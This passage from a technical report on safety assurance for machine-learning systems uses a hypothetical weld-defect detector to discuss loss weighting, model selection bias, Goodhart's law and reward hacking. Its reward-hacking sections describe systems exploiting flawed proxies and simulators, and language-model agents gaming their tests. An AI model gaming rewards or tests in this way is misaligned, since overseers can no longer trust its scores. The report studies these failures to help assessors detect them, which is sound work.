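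Correcting for the changed class proportions repaired the probabilities after discarding examples, but not after SMOTE, because the invented examples also change what the rare class looks like. After SMOTE, the developer has to recalibrate the scores on real data. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) did this for images of cervical cells with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. The study fitted the constant on 15% of each training portion, held out from the network's training, and measured the result on separate test images. Temperature scaling alone cannot undo a class weight in a two-class detector, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the constant, even if the actual chance of a defect is 1%.

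### Constraints

A class weight sets how much a miss matters in training, but a safety requirement usually limits how many misses are acceptable. Constrained training applies that limit directly, for example by minimising false alarms while requiring the detector to find at least 90% of defects.

Sensitivity is based on a count, so the developer again needs a surrogate. With a decision threshold of 0.5, every missed defect has a cross-entropy penalty of at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average penalty on defective films is no more than 0.069, the detector can therefore miss at most 10% of them. Developers commonly enforce such a limit by raising the class weight on defects while the average penalty is too high and lowering it once the average falls below the limit. This constrained training is class weighting with automatic adjustment, so it distorts the scores in the same way.

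An assessor can trace the limit back to the hazard analysis more easily than a weight of 99. But the limit applies only to the training films. A large network can learn to classify nearly all of those correctly, and the limit then has no further effect, even though the network might find only 80% of the defects on new films. The developer still has to measure sensitivity on films not used in training.

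### Worst-group training

An overall limit on misses can also hide one type of defect that the detector handles badly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, addresses this by minimising the loss of the group with the worst result. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the objective as

min over *f* of max over λ of Σ λ_g × L_g(*f*),

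where *f* is the model, L_g is its average loss on group *g*, and the λ_g are non-negative shares that add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the maximum puts the whole weight on the worst group.

Suppose cracks make up 5% of the defective training films. One version of the weld detector has a loss of 0.10 on other defects and 0.90 on cracks, which averages 0.14. Another has losses of 0.16 and 0.30, which average 0.167. Ordinary training favours the version that is worse on cracks, and Group DRO favours the other one.

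The improvement may reduce performance on other defects. Suppose worst-group training raises the share of cracks found from 50% to 80%, but lowers the share of other defects found from 97% to 95%. Among 100 defects, 5 of them cracks, the detector finds 1.5 more cracks and 1.9 fewer other defects on average. It misses more defects in total, so the change improves safety only if cracks are more dangerous than the rest.

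Some experiments have found such costs. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained models on small image collections, mostly of 800 examples. Group DRO improved accuracy on minority groups, but in some cases the models became less accurate on majority groups and less confident. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), where a model assigned codes and sub-codes, standard Group DRO lowered the average surrogate loss across groups but worsened the performance metric, reducing the F1 score by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 points for sub-codes. A modified version raised both scores by 1.13 points.

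Another approach, which needs fewer resources, is to train the network normally and then retrain only its last layer on rebalanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared several ways of balancing the classes on four standard benchmarks. The choice of method greatly affected accuracy in the worst group but barely changed average accuracy, except when the method discarded data. Results differ on whether last-layer retraining beats Group DRO. The reproducibility study got better results from Group DRO than from a simple form of last-layer retraining, while *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) got better results from a more refined form, which also needed fewer group labels. A developer would have to try both approaches on weld films.

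Either way, someone has to define the groups, and they can't label a subgroup they haven't noticed, such as the pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. The group with the highest loss may also be the wrong one to prioritise. If radiographers disagree about a harmless kind of surface mark, its loss will stay high regardless of training, and Group DRO will keep giving it more weight, leaving less for cracks.

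### Selecting the version by the safety metric

The developer can also keep the training loss unchanged and account for safety when choosing between trained versions. For the weld detector, the developer could adjust each version's decision threshold until it finds 98 of the 100 defects in the validation set, reject any version that misses a large defect, and choose the remaining version with the fewest false alarms. Comparing all versions at a threshold of 0.5 would be unfair, because 0.5 may be cautious for one network and lax for another.

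Model selection can use the actual count of missed defects, because choosing among trained models doesn't require a gradient. It still requires judgement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, five versions of a vision system all exceed the minimum accuracy for every type of object, but each is best at a different type, so the right choice may differ between country roads and cities. Selection also can't supply an ability that training never produced, so it won't help if none of the models can detect tight cracks.

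Its other drawback is that the winning score is too high, as with the 20 versions that all had a true sensitivity of 90%. The size of the effect depends on the standard error of each score, which on 100 defective films is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which gives 95.6%. That calculation assumes a normal distribution. The exact binomial figure is 95.2%.

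The table extends this to other numbers of versions. It also shows how often the best version would find at least 96 of the 100 defects, which is the result needed to demonstrate 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence.

| Versions compared | Average score of the best | Chance that the best finds at least 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 11% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 38% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 91% |

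A developer who tries 100 versions and reports the best validation score is therefore almost certain to "pass" with a detector that only just has 90% sensitivity. Developers can easily underestimate how many versions they have tried. If a developer saves each network after every pass through the training data and keeps the best copy, 20 training runs of 50 passes produce 1,000 candidates. Their errors overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller than for 1,000 independent versions but larger than for 20. Autor and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by its result on the test images. They did this for both methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the individual figures are probably somewhat flattering.

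A fresh test set brings the winner's average score back to 90%, because luck on the validation films has no connection with which new films the winner will get wrong. A single score on 100 new defective films can still be three points too high or too low, so the fresh set corrects the bias without making the estimate more precise. (It must also be independent of everything the developer has used, a condition with rules of its own.)

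Some versions are usually better than others, so selection helps, but by less than the difference in scores. Suppose the versions' true sensitivities are spread around 90% with a standard deviation of three points, and the standard error of each score is also three points. If the distributions are roughly normal, a version that scores 96% on the validation films has an expected true sensitivity of about 93%, which is three points above the average rather than six.

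Terminology can hide this problem. Hawkins and colleagues use "internal test data" for the films on which developers compare versions, and "verification data" for the films that a separate team withholds from the developers. In this report's terms, the internal test data is a validation set. An assessor who sees a "test result" should ask whether it influenced the choice of model.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

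In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours behaviour that earns more total reward. The developer has to write the reward, which is an optimisation metric. Adelard expects developers to justify that the reward correctly represents the requirements, which it explains as "meeting all requirements optimises the reward function". A safety argument needs the converse, that any behaviour which maximises the reward meets all the requirements.

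A hypothetical robot carries an X-ray camera along a pipe and has to photograph 20 welds. It earns one point for each sharp image, up to a maximum of 20. A robot that takes one sharp image of every weld earns 20 points, so meeting the requirement optimises the reward. But a robot that takes 20 sharp images of the same weld also earns 20 points and leaves 19 welds uninspected. The developer can close this loophole by giving points only for the first sharp image of each weld, but has to think of the loophole first.

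Even if the behaviour that maximises the reward is safe, the trained robot may not be, because training seldom reaches the maximum exactly. Suppose the robot loses ten points whenever it hits the pipe, and hits it once in 1,000 trips. These collisions reduce its average reward by 0.01 out of 20, too little to notice among the ordinary variations between training runs. A penalty of 10,000 would reduce the average by ten points, but the robot would still have to experience collisions in training to learn how to avoid them. The developer therefore needs to show that behaviour with a nearly maximal reward is also safe, in situations that the simulator may rarely or never have produced.

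The simulator can introduce errors of its own. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes a reward that is poorly linked to the desired behaviour from a simulated environment that responds wrongly to the system's actions. In either case, the system may learn to exploit the flaw. For example, a robot could learn to squeeze through a gap that exists only in the simulator. The Club suggests using one simulator for training and another for evaluation, but warns that this is expensive and that the results may be hard to compare. Both simulators can also be built on the same mistaken assumption about the plant.

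A more practical approach is not to rely on the reward to control the most serious hazards. Adelard considers AI easier to justify where engineers can restrict its actions to a range known to be safe even if the AI fails. A mechanical stop that keeps the robot's arm away from the pipe works whatever reward the AI was trained on. The developer can then use the reward to improve speed and image quality, and count missed welds and attempted collisions separately.

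### What a justification should contain

The justification for an optimisation metric should explain how the metric relates to the safety requirement, which alternatives the developer rejected, where the metric and the requirement are known to differ, and which check would show that the difference was causing harm. The developer doesn't have to prove that the metric is the best possible one. The table gives a short justification for the invented weld detector, with invented results.

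| Part of the justification | Entry for the weld detector |
|---|---|
| Link to the requirement | The detector may miss at most 10% of dangerous defects. Unweighted cross-entropy trains it to rank films by the chance of a defect. The developer then chooses the version with the fewest false alarms among those that find 98 of 100 validation defects and every large one. |
| Rejected alternatives | Validation accuracy, because it favoured model A over model B. A class weight of 99, because it found no more defects at the same number of false alarms. Group DRO, because there were only 40 training films with cracks. |
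| Known mismatches | Cross-entropy treats small and large defects alike. Cracks are too rare to affect the average loss much. The winning validation score is inflated. |
| Check for harm | After each training run, sensitivity by defect size and type. If the loss improves but the detector misses more cracks or large defects, the developer rejects that version. A separate team tests the chosen version once on fresh films. |

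The check is the part most worth an assessor's time, because it has to use something other than the metric it is checking. If the developer of the weld detector monitored only the average loss, they could not tell that the detector was getting worse at cracks. *STaR-DRO* found the harm from standard Group DRO because it measured F1 as well as the group losses. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast screening, likewise compares training losses by how safely the resulting system can dismiss mammograms without a further reading, as well as by calibration.

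The developer should also decide beforehand what result would count as harm. With only five cracks in the validation set, one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The developer could collect more films of cracks or have a radiographer examine every missed crack. A rule to "keep an eye on cracks" is too vague, because the developer would still have to decide what counts as harm after a favoured version had failed.

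## Why a proxy metric can improve while safety does not

Developers cannot train a weld detector directly on the requirement that no dangerous defect enters service undetected, because they cannot measure this during development. They use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the safety property, such as cross-entropy loss or the share of test defects that the detector flags. A better proxy score often means a safer detector, at least at first. But training, tuning and selection act directly on the score, and they affect safety only to the extent that the score and safety are linked.

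The argument for worrying about this has three premises:

- The proxy and the safety property agree imperfectly.
- Optimisation searches for high values of the proxy.
- Some of those high values come from the disagreement, without any gain in safety.

The conclusion is that stronger optimisation can widen the gap between the proxy and the safety property.

A weld detector's test score is clearly an imperfect proxy for safety, because the test films are only a sample, some labels are wrong, and no film shows what the radiographer will do with a flag. This mismatch can mislead optimisation only if it differs between candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always differs from the true value by the same constant. Every score is wrong, but the candidates are still ranked correctly, so choosing the highest score also chooses the best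 system. Two mislabelled films that count against every version of the detector would be just as harmless.

Any metric that drives training or selection is optimised by definition, but how strongly varies enormously. A developer who trains one network and tests it once has hardly optimised the test score, while one who keeps the best of 1,000 saved versions has optimised the validation score considerably.

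The candidates a search can reach determine whether high proxy scores come from the metric's disagreement with safety. If no version of the detector can read the site markers on the films, the markers can't raise any version's score, but a larger network or a longer search may produce a version that can. Good agreement between the metric and safety under weak optimisation is therefore poor evidence that they will agree under strong optimisation.

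Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not imply that safety falls. If a proxy rises by six points while safety improves by three, the gap has widened and the developer's claim is exaggerated, but the system is safer than before. Safety falls only if the errors behave in particular ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified conditions for several patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

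### Four forms of Goodhart's law

People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

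Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the chosen candidate is on average worse than its score suggests. For example, if 20 versions of a detector are equally good, the highest validation score among them is inflated by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because every inexact metric contains some error to select for.

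Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose the developer of the invented detector keeps lowering the decision threshold to raise sensitivity. Model B flags 495 of 10,000 films and finds 95 of the 100 defects, and the radiographer confirms them all. At a much lower threshold, the detector flags 5,000 films and finds 99 defects. The radiographer now has about ten times as many films to read and overlooks one defect in ten, so the plant repairs only 89. Sensitivity has risen from 95% to 99%, but the plant is less safe because it repairs six fewer defects.

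Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of this failure. The developer may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of settings, or the rule may be correct within that range but stop applying outside it, for instance when the radiographer's queue no longer fits into a shift. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate.

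In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose sites with sharper radiographs miss fewer defects because careful crews take better films and inspect them better. The developer adds software that sharpens the edges in every film. Measured sharpness rises, but the software doesn't add information about the weld or make crews more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Their other causal forms involve intervening on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, or on a step between them.

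Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Suppose the plant pays its welding contractor a bonus for every weld the detector clears. The crews notice that the detector flags fewer welds when they grind the surface smooth, so they grind more and leave the cracks in place. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Even without a bonus, a supplier who knows which public films a plant uses to compare detectors can tune its product to them. Language-model agents that game their tests raise a similar problem.

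*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about selecting for noise. Both objections have some force, but the distinctions are still useful to an assessor because the remedies differ. More test films would reduce the luck in a score, but they would not reveal the radiographer's queue, the pointless sharpening or the ground welds.

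### The simplest model: independent normal errors

Write *M* = *S* + *E*, where *M* is the metric, *S* is the safety value and *E* is the error. Suppose that across the candidate versions *S* and *E* are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The expected safety of a version with metric value *m* then lies on a straight line through zero. The slope of the line is the covariance of *S* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Since *S* and *E* are independent, the covariance is simply Var(*S*), so

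expected *S*, given *M* = *m*, is *m* × Var(*S*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*E*)).

If the variance in true performance between versions equals the error variance, half of the apparent gain is real on average. A detector version that scored six points above average on 100 defective validation films therefore had an expected true advantage of only three points. With 900 films, the error variance would be a ninth as large, and the expected true advantage would be nine-tenths of the apparent gain.

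The exaggeration grows in proportion to *m*, so stronger selection increases it. But expected safety also rises whenever the metric does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a version of this formula to show that errors of this kind can't by themselves make the true value fall. A developer who knows the two variances can also correct the exaggeration by multiplication.

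The metric becomes less useful for comparing the highest-scoring versions. With equal variances, the correlation between *M* and *S* is 0.71 across all versions, but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest metric values. As selection gets stronger, the correlation shrinks towards zero while the expected value of the goal keeps rising, a pattern that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls benign.

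Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. If *S* and *E* have covariance *c*, the slope becomes

(Var(*S*) + *c*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*E*) + 2*c*).

The slope is negative if *c* is below −Var(*S*), in which case a higher metric means lower expected safety. For example, if Var(*S*) is 1, Var(*E*) is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the slope is −0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this case out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. A developer can't simply assume that, but could notice the problem early, because the metric and safety would be negatively correlated even among ordinary versions. This happened with accuracy for the invented models A and B, where the more accurate model missed more defects.

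### Why heavy-tailed errors can be worse

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed one, and this can reverse the effect of optimisation.

Suppose *S* has a standard deviation of 1, and so does *E* in 99% of detector versions. In the other 1%, a fault in the scoring software gives *E* a standard deviation of 10. The errors still average zero and are independent of safety.

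| Metric value | Expected safety if all errors are ordinary | Expected safety if 1% of versions are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

To score 6, an ordinary version needs both exceptional safety and exceptional luck, while a faulty one needs only a moderately large error. As a result, about 91% of the versions that score 6 are faulty, although only 1% of all versions are. A developer who accepts a version that scores 4 can expect it to be much safer than average, but a developer who insists on a 6 loses most of that advantage.

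El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a metric depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), summarising such results, explains that optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because an extreme score then probably reflects an extreme goal value.

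The result depends on where large errors occur as well as on the thickness of the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that example, the goal's expected value falls towards its minimum as optimisation gets stronger, and it falls faster when the error has the lighter tail.

These theorems describe what happens as optimisation pressure on the metric grows without limit. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so its error is bounded too, while a reward in reinforcement learning may have no upper limit. But a bounded metric can still be badly misleading, for example if the detector had learned to recognise a site marker.

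### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Researchers speak of reward hacking when a system earns a high proxy reward but does badly by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies make this impossible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the total reward it can expect. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

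*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means the system can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Any proxy that usefully simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable.

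Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, the proxy and the owner's values never rank two policies in opposite orders. They can once the robot is able to act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected score of 0.5 on both scales. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's scale, so the proxy ranks the less useful robot higher.

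The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Total reward is then a linear function of how often the system takes each action in each state. Two such functions that never conflict across an open set of policies must rank those policies the same way. The result still holds for policies that are all nearly optimal, or all nearly free of randomness.

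For any finite list of distinct policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A developer choosing between 20 finished detectors is in a similar position, but still has to find such a metric, and models A and B show that accuracy is not one.

The theorem establishes what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that would probably never arise in training. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

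*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, optimising it counts as hacking only when the optimised system does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In a safety assessment, the base policy could be the existing process. A weld detector that found fewer dangerous defects than the radiographers it replaced would then fail, however good its proxy score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in this less strict sense.

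### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2022. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model to score highly on it. Collecting enough human judgements to see where this goes wrong would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

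They applied two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n*, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score *R* followed two curves:

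- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*);
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The coefficients α and β, which Gao and colleagues fitted to the results, control the gold score's early rise and later decline. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, using the proxy to choose from about 150 answers would give the peak gold score of 1.0, and using it to choose from 60,000 would give 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to all the results afterwards.

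Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model did not noticeably increase over-optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence, intended to keep the language model close to its original behaviour, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed errors can't explain it. The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of human judgement, so it doesn't measure any disagreement between the gold model and what people want.

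*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain was roughly proportional to

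√min(ln *N*, *K*),

where *N* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Optimising much beyond ln *N* therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit, but only slowly. An increase from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *N*, so the greatest achievable gain rises by about 41%. The formula fitted their results closely, but the theory behind it assumes independent, normally distributed rewards and describes a ceiling, not the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

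*Rubric Dropout* (2026) did find a decline in the gold score while the proxy, which scores answers against a list of criteria, kept improving. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations and jargon. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. This looks like causal Goodhart, since adding citations to an answer doesn't improve its reasoning.

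All these experiments used language models, which can vary their answers in far more ways than a detector that either flags a film or clears it, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a weld detector. But the experiments show that a developer can't tell from a rising proxy score alone whether the system is still improving.

### When the target itself is wrong

A proxy can also be wrong before anyone optimises it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, a convenient proxy for illness because sick people generally need more care. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick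 White patients.

At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. The software covered 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study.

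More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost itself understated Black patients' needs. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an assessor who compared its predictions with actual spending would have found nothing wrong. This is not strictly an example of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy becomes less reliable once it is optimised, because cost was a flawed proxy from the start.

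The remedy was to change the algorithm's target. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that made risk prediction much fairer and more accurate. The 46.5% figure describes what removing the disparity would achieve, not the measured result of this correction. The review also notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

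Choosing a better target requires candidates to compare. The study of racial biases in health datasets compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, and concluded that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased of the three. This method can't identify a better target if nobody has recorded it.

A weld detector trained on repair records, which are easier to obtain than expert labels, could have the same kind of error. Suppose there are 100 dangerous defects in accessible pipes and 100 in hard-to-reach pipes, and the plant repaired 90 of the accessible defects but only 45 of the others. A detector that learned the repair records perfectly would have a sensitivity of 100% when tested against them, but it would find only 135 of the 200 defects, and fewer than half of those in hard-to-reach pipes.

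### The case for using proxies anyway

A developer might reply that every measurable quantity is a proxy for something, so this criticism would rule out all evidence. The IDx-DR trial compared the system with expert gradings of photographs rather than with patients' later eyesight, and it was still informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score improved before it declined, and four of Pan's nine settings showed no hacking. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Even *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which criticises the field's overemphasis on metrics, proposes ways to reduce the harm they do.

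Being a proxy is no reason to reject a metric, but a proxy's past success only supports its use under similar amounts of optimisation. In the medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, a check at step 200 would have shown the proxy and the gold score rising together, with no hint of the decline that began 40 steps later. The developer should therefore show that the proxy still tracks safety in the final version, after all the training and selection. This is a reasonable request because it means checking one system against other evidence, not proving that the proxy works in general.

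### How well the defences work

Averaging several metrics reduces the errors they don't share. In the normal model with equal variances, half of the gain in a single metric is real. If the developer averages four such metrics with independent errors, the error variance falls to a quarter and 80% of the gain is real. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 62%, and adding more metrics cannot raise it above 67%. Four sensitivity scores from the same collection of films share their labels and site markers, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

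Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining metrics in future research but report no results for it. Aouad and colleagues cite work on reward models in which combining several proxies, or using deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* reduced over-optimisation by leaving out some of the criteria during training. For a weld detector, setting a separate threshold for each metric prevents a good score on one from offsetting a poor score on another, which averaging allows.

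Another defence is to withhold a metric from the optimisation. Suppose its error is independent of the error in the optimised metric. In the normal model with equal variances, a version that scores *m* on the optimised metric will then average *m*/2 on the withheld one, which is also its expected safety. Fresh test films work this way. A withheld metric reveals the exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, and it can't reveal an error that both metrics share. Like a test set, it also loses its independence once the developer uses it to make choices.

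Limits on optimisation can prevent some of the damage. The developer can stop training earlier, compare fewer versions or keep the system close to one whose behaviour is already known. In the example with faulty scoring software, a developer who stopped at a metric value of 4 would do better than one who went on to 6. But the developer needs some measurement of safety itself to know where to stop, and a limit that is too strict gives up real improvements. Limiting the KL divergence from the known system may also not be enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with a very high proxy reward, a low KL penalty and a low true reward.

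Developers of language models can also retrain the proxy on new human judgements during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimisation into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*, if α and β stayed the same across rounds. A second round would add 0.69β*d*, while an eleventh would add less than 0.10β*d*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

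Only a direct check of outcomes would have exposed the health-cost error, because other cost metrics would have shared it. For the weld detector, the plant could cut open a random sample of cleared welds. This check would not depend on the labels, the films or the radiographer's judgement, but missed defects are so rare that finding none in the sample would be weak evidence that the detector is safe. Model B clears 9,505 of 10,000 welds, including 5 with a dangerous defect. If the plant cut open 500 of the cleared welds, it would have a 76% chance of finding no defects. With model A, which clears 30 defective welds, the chance would still be 21%.

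The plant could learn more by sending welds with known defects through the whole process, including the radiographer and the final check, without telling the staff which ones. This measures how many defects would reach service, if the planted defects resemble real ones. Cutting open only the cleared welds with the highest scores would probably find more missed defects for the same effort, but would not give the detector's overall miss rate.

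## Choosing test cases and deciding how many are enough

A test score applies only to conditions like those the developer tested. A test strategy therefore has to specify which conditions to include, how many cases to take from each, and how to keep those cases separate from the training data. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says it is hard to generalise from any one test of an AI component, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output.

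### From operating conditions to test cases

The developer starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the hypothetical weld detector, these are the conditions that could change how a defect looks on the film.

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weld type | butt, fillet, socket, branch | 4 |
| Defect type | crack, lack of fusion, slag, porosity | 4 |
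| Wall thickness | thin, medium, thick | 3 |
| Film density | light, normal, dark | 3 |
| Defect size | small, large | 2 |
| X-ray equipment | old, new | 2 |

There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations. As calculated below, the developer needs at least 59 defects to show that the detector finds more than 95% of defects. The developer would need almost 34,000 to show this separately for every combination. If 1% of welds are defective, the plant would have to make 3.4 million welds to produce that many.

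The developer therefore needs a less demanding coverage target. Pairwise coverage is a common choice, and it requires every pair of values, such as "crack" and "thick wall", to occur together on at least one test film. The table contains 133 pairs, and 16 well-chosen films can cover them all. But 16 films can include at most 16 of the 48 combinations of weld type, defect type and wall thickness, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination. One film per pair also shows only that the detector worked once. A stricter plan might add at least five films for each combination of defect type, size and wall thickness, which makes 120 films, and 59 films of cracks, the most dangerous defect.

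Some hazardous cases, such as a tight crack at an angle to the X-ray beam and imaged on scratched film, are so rare that neither a random sample nor a coverage table will include them. The developer can find such cases by checking the hazard analysis and incident reports and by asking radiographers what they have nearly missed, and then add them to the test set.

It is hard to check that the list of conditions is complete. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration expects data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs. This expectation is clear when a function has a few numerical inputs, such as altitude and speed, but nobody can list all valid radiographs.

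The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to look for practical methods. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the views of the contractors Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, not EASA's. The contractors worked on transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, detecting damage to aircraft, and preventing drone collisions. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tried methods on small datasets, larger ones and finally aviation data.

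No method could separate the effects of even some of these factors, and every result needed expert interpretation, so an assessor should be sceptical of any single score for completeness. The contractors still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, except on speech data. They recommend using the operational design domain to specify what data to collect, and the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

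### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

To estimate how often the detector will fail at the plant, the developer needs a random sample of the welds the plant will produce. Concentrating on difficult films is a better way to find out how it fails, but it does not give a failure rate. If testers keep trying films until they have found 20 missed cracks, the count of 20 reflects only how long they searched.

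Many test sets lie in between. They are enriched, meaning that the developer has included more of some kinds of case than would occur in use. An enriched sample can still give a rate if the developer knows how common each kind is at the plant and weights the results accordingly:

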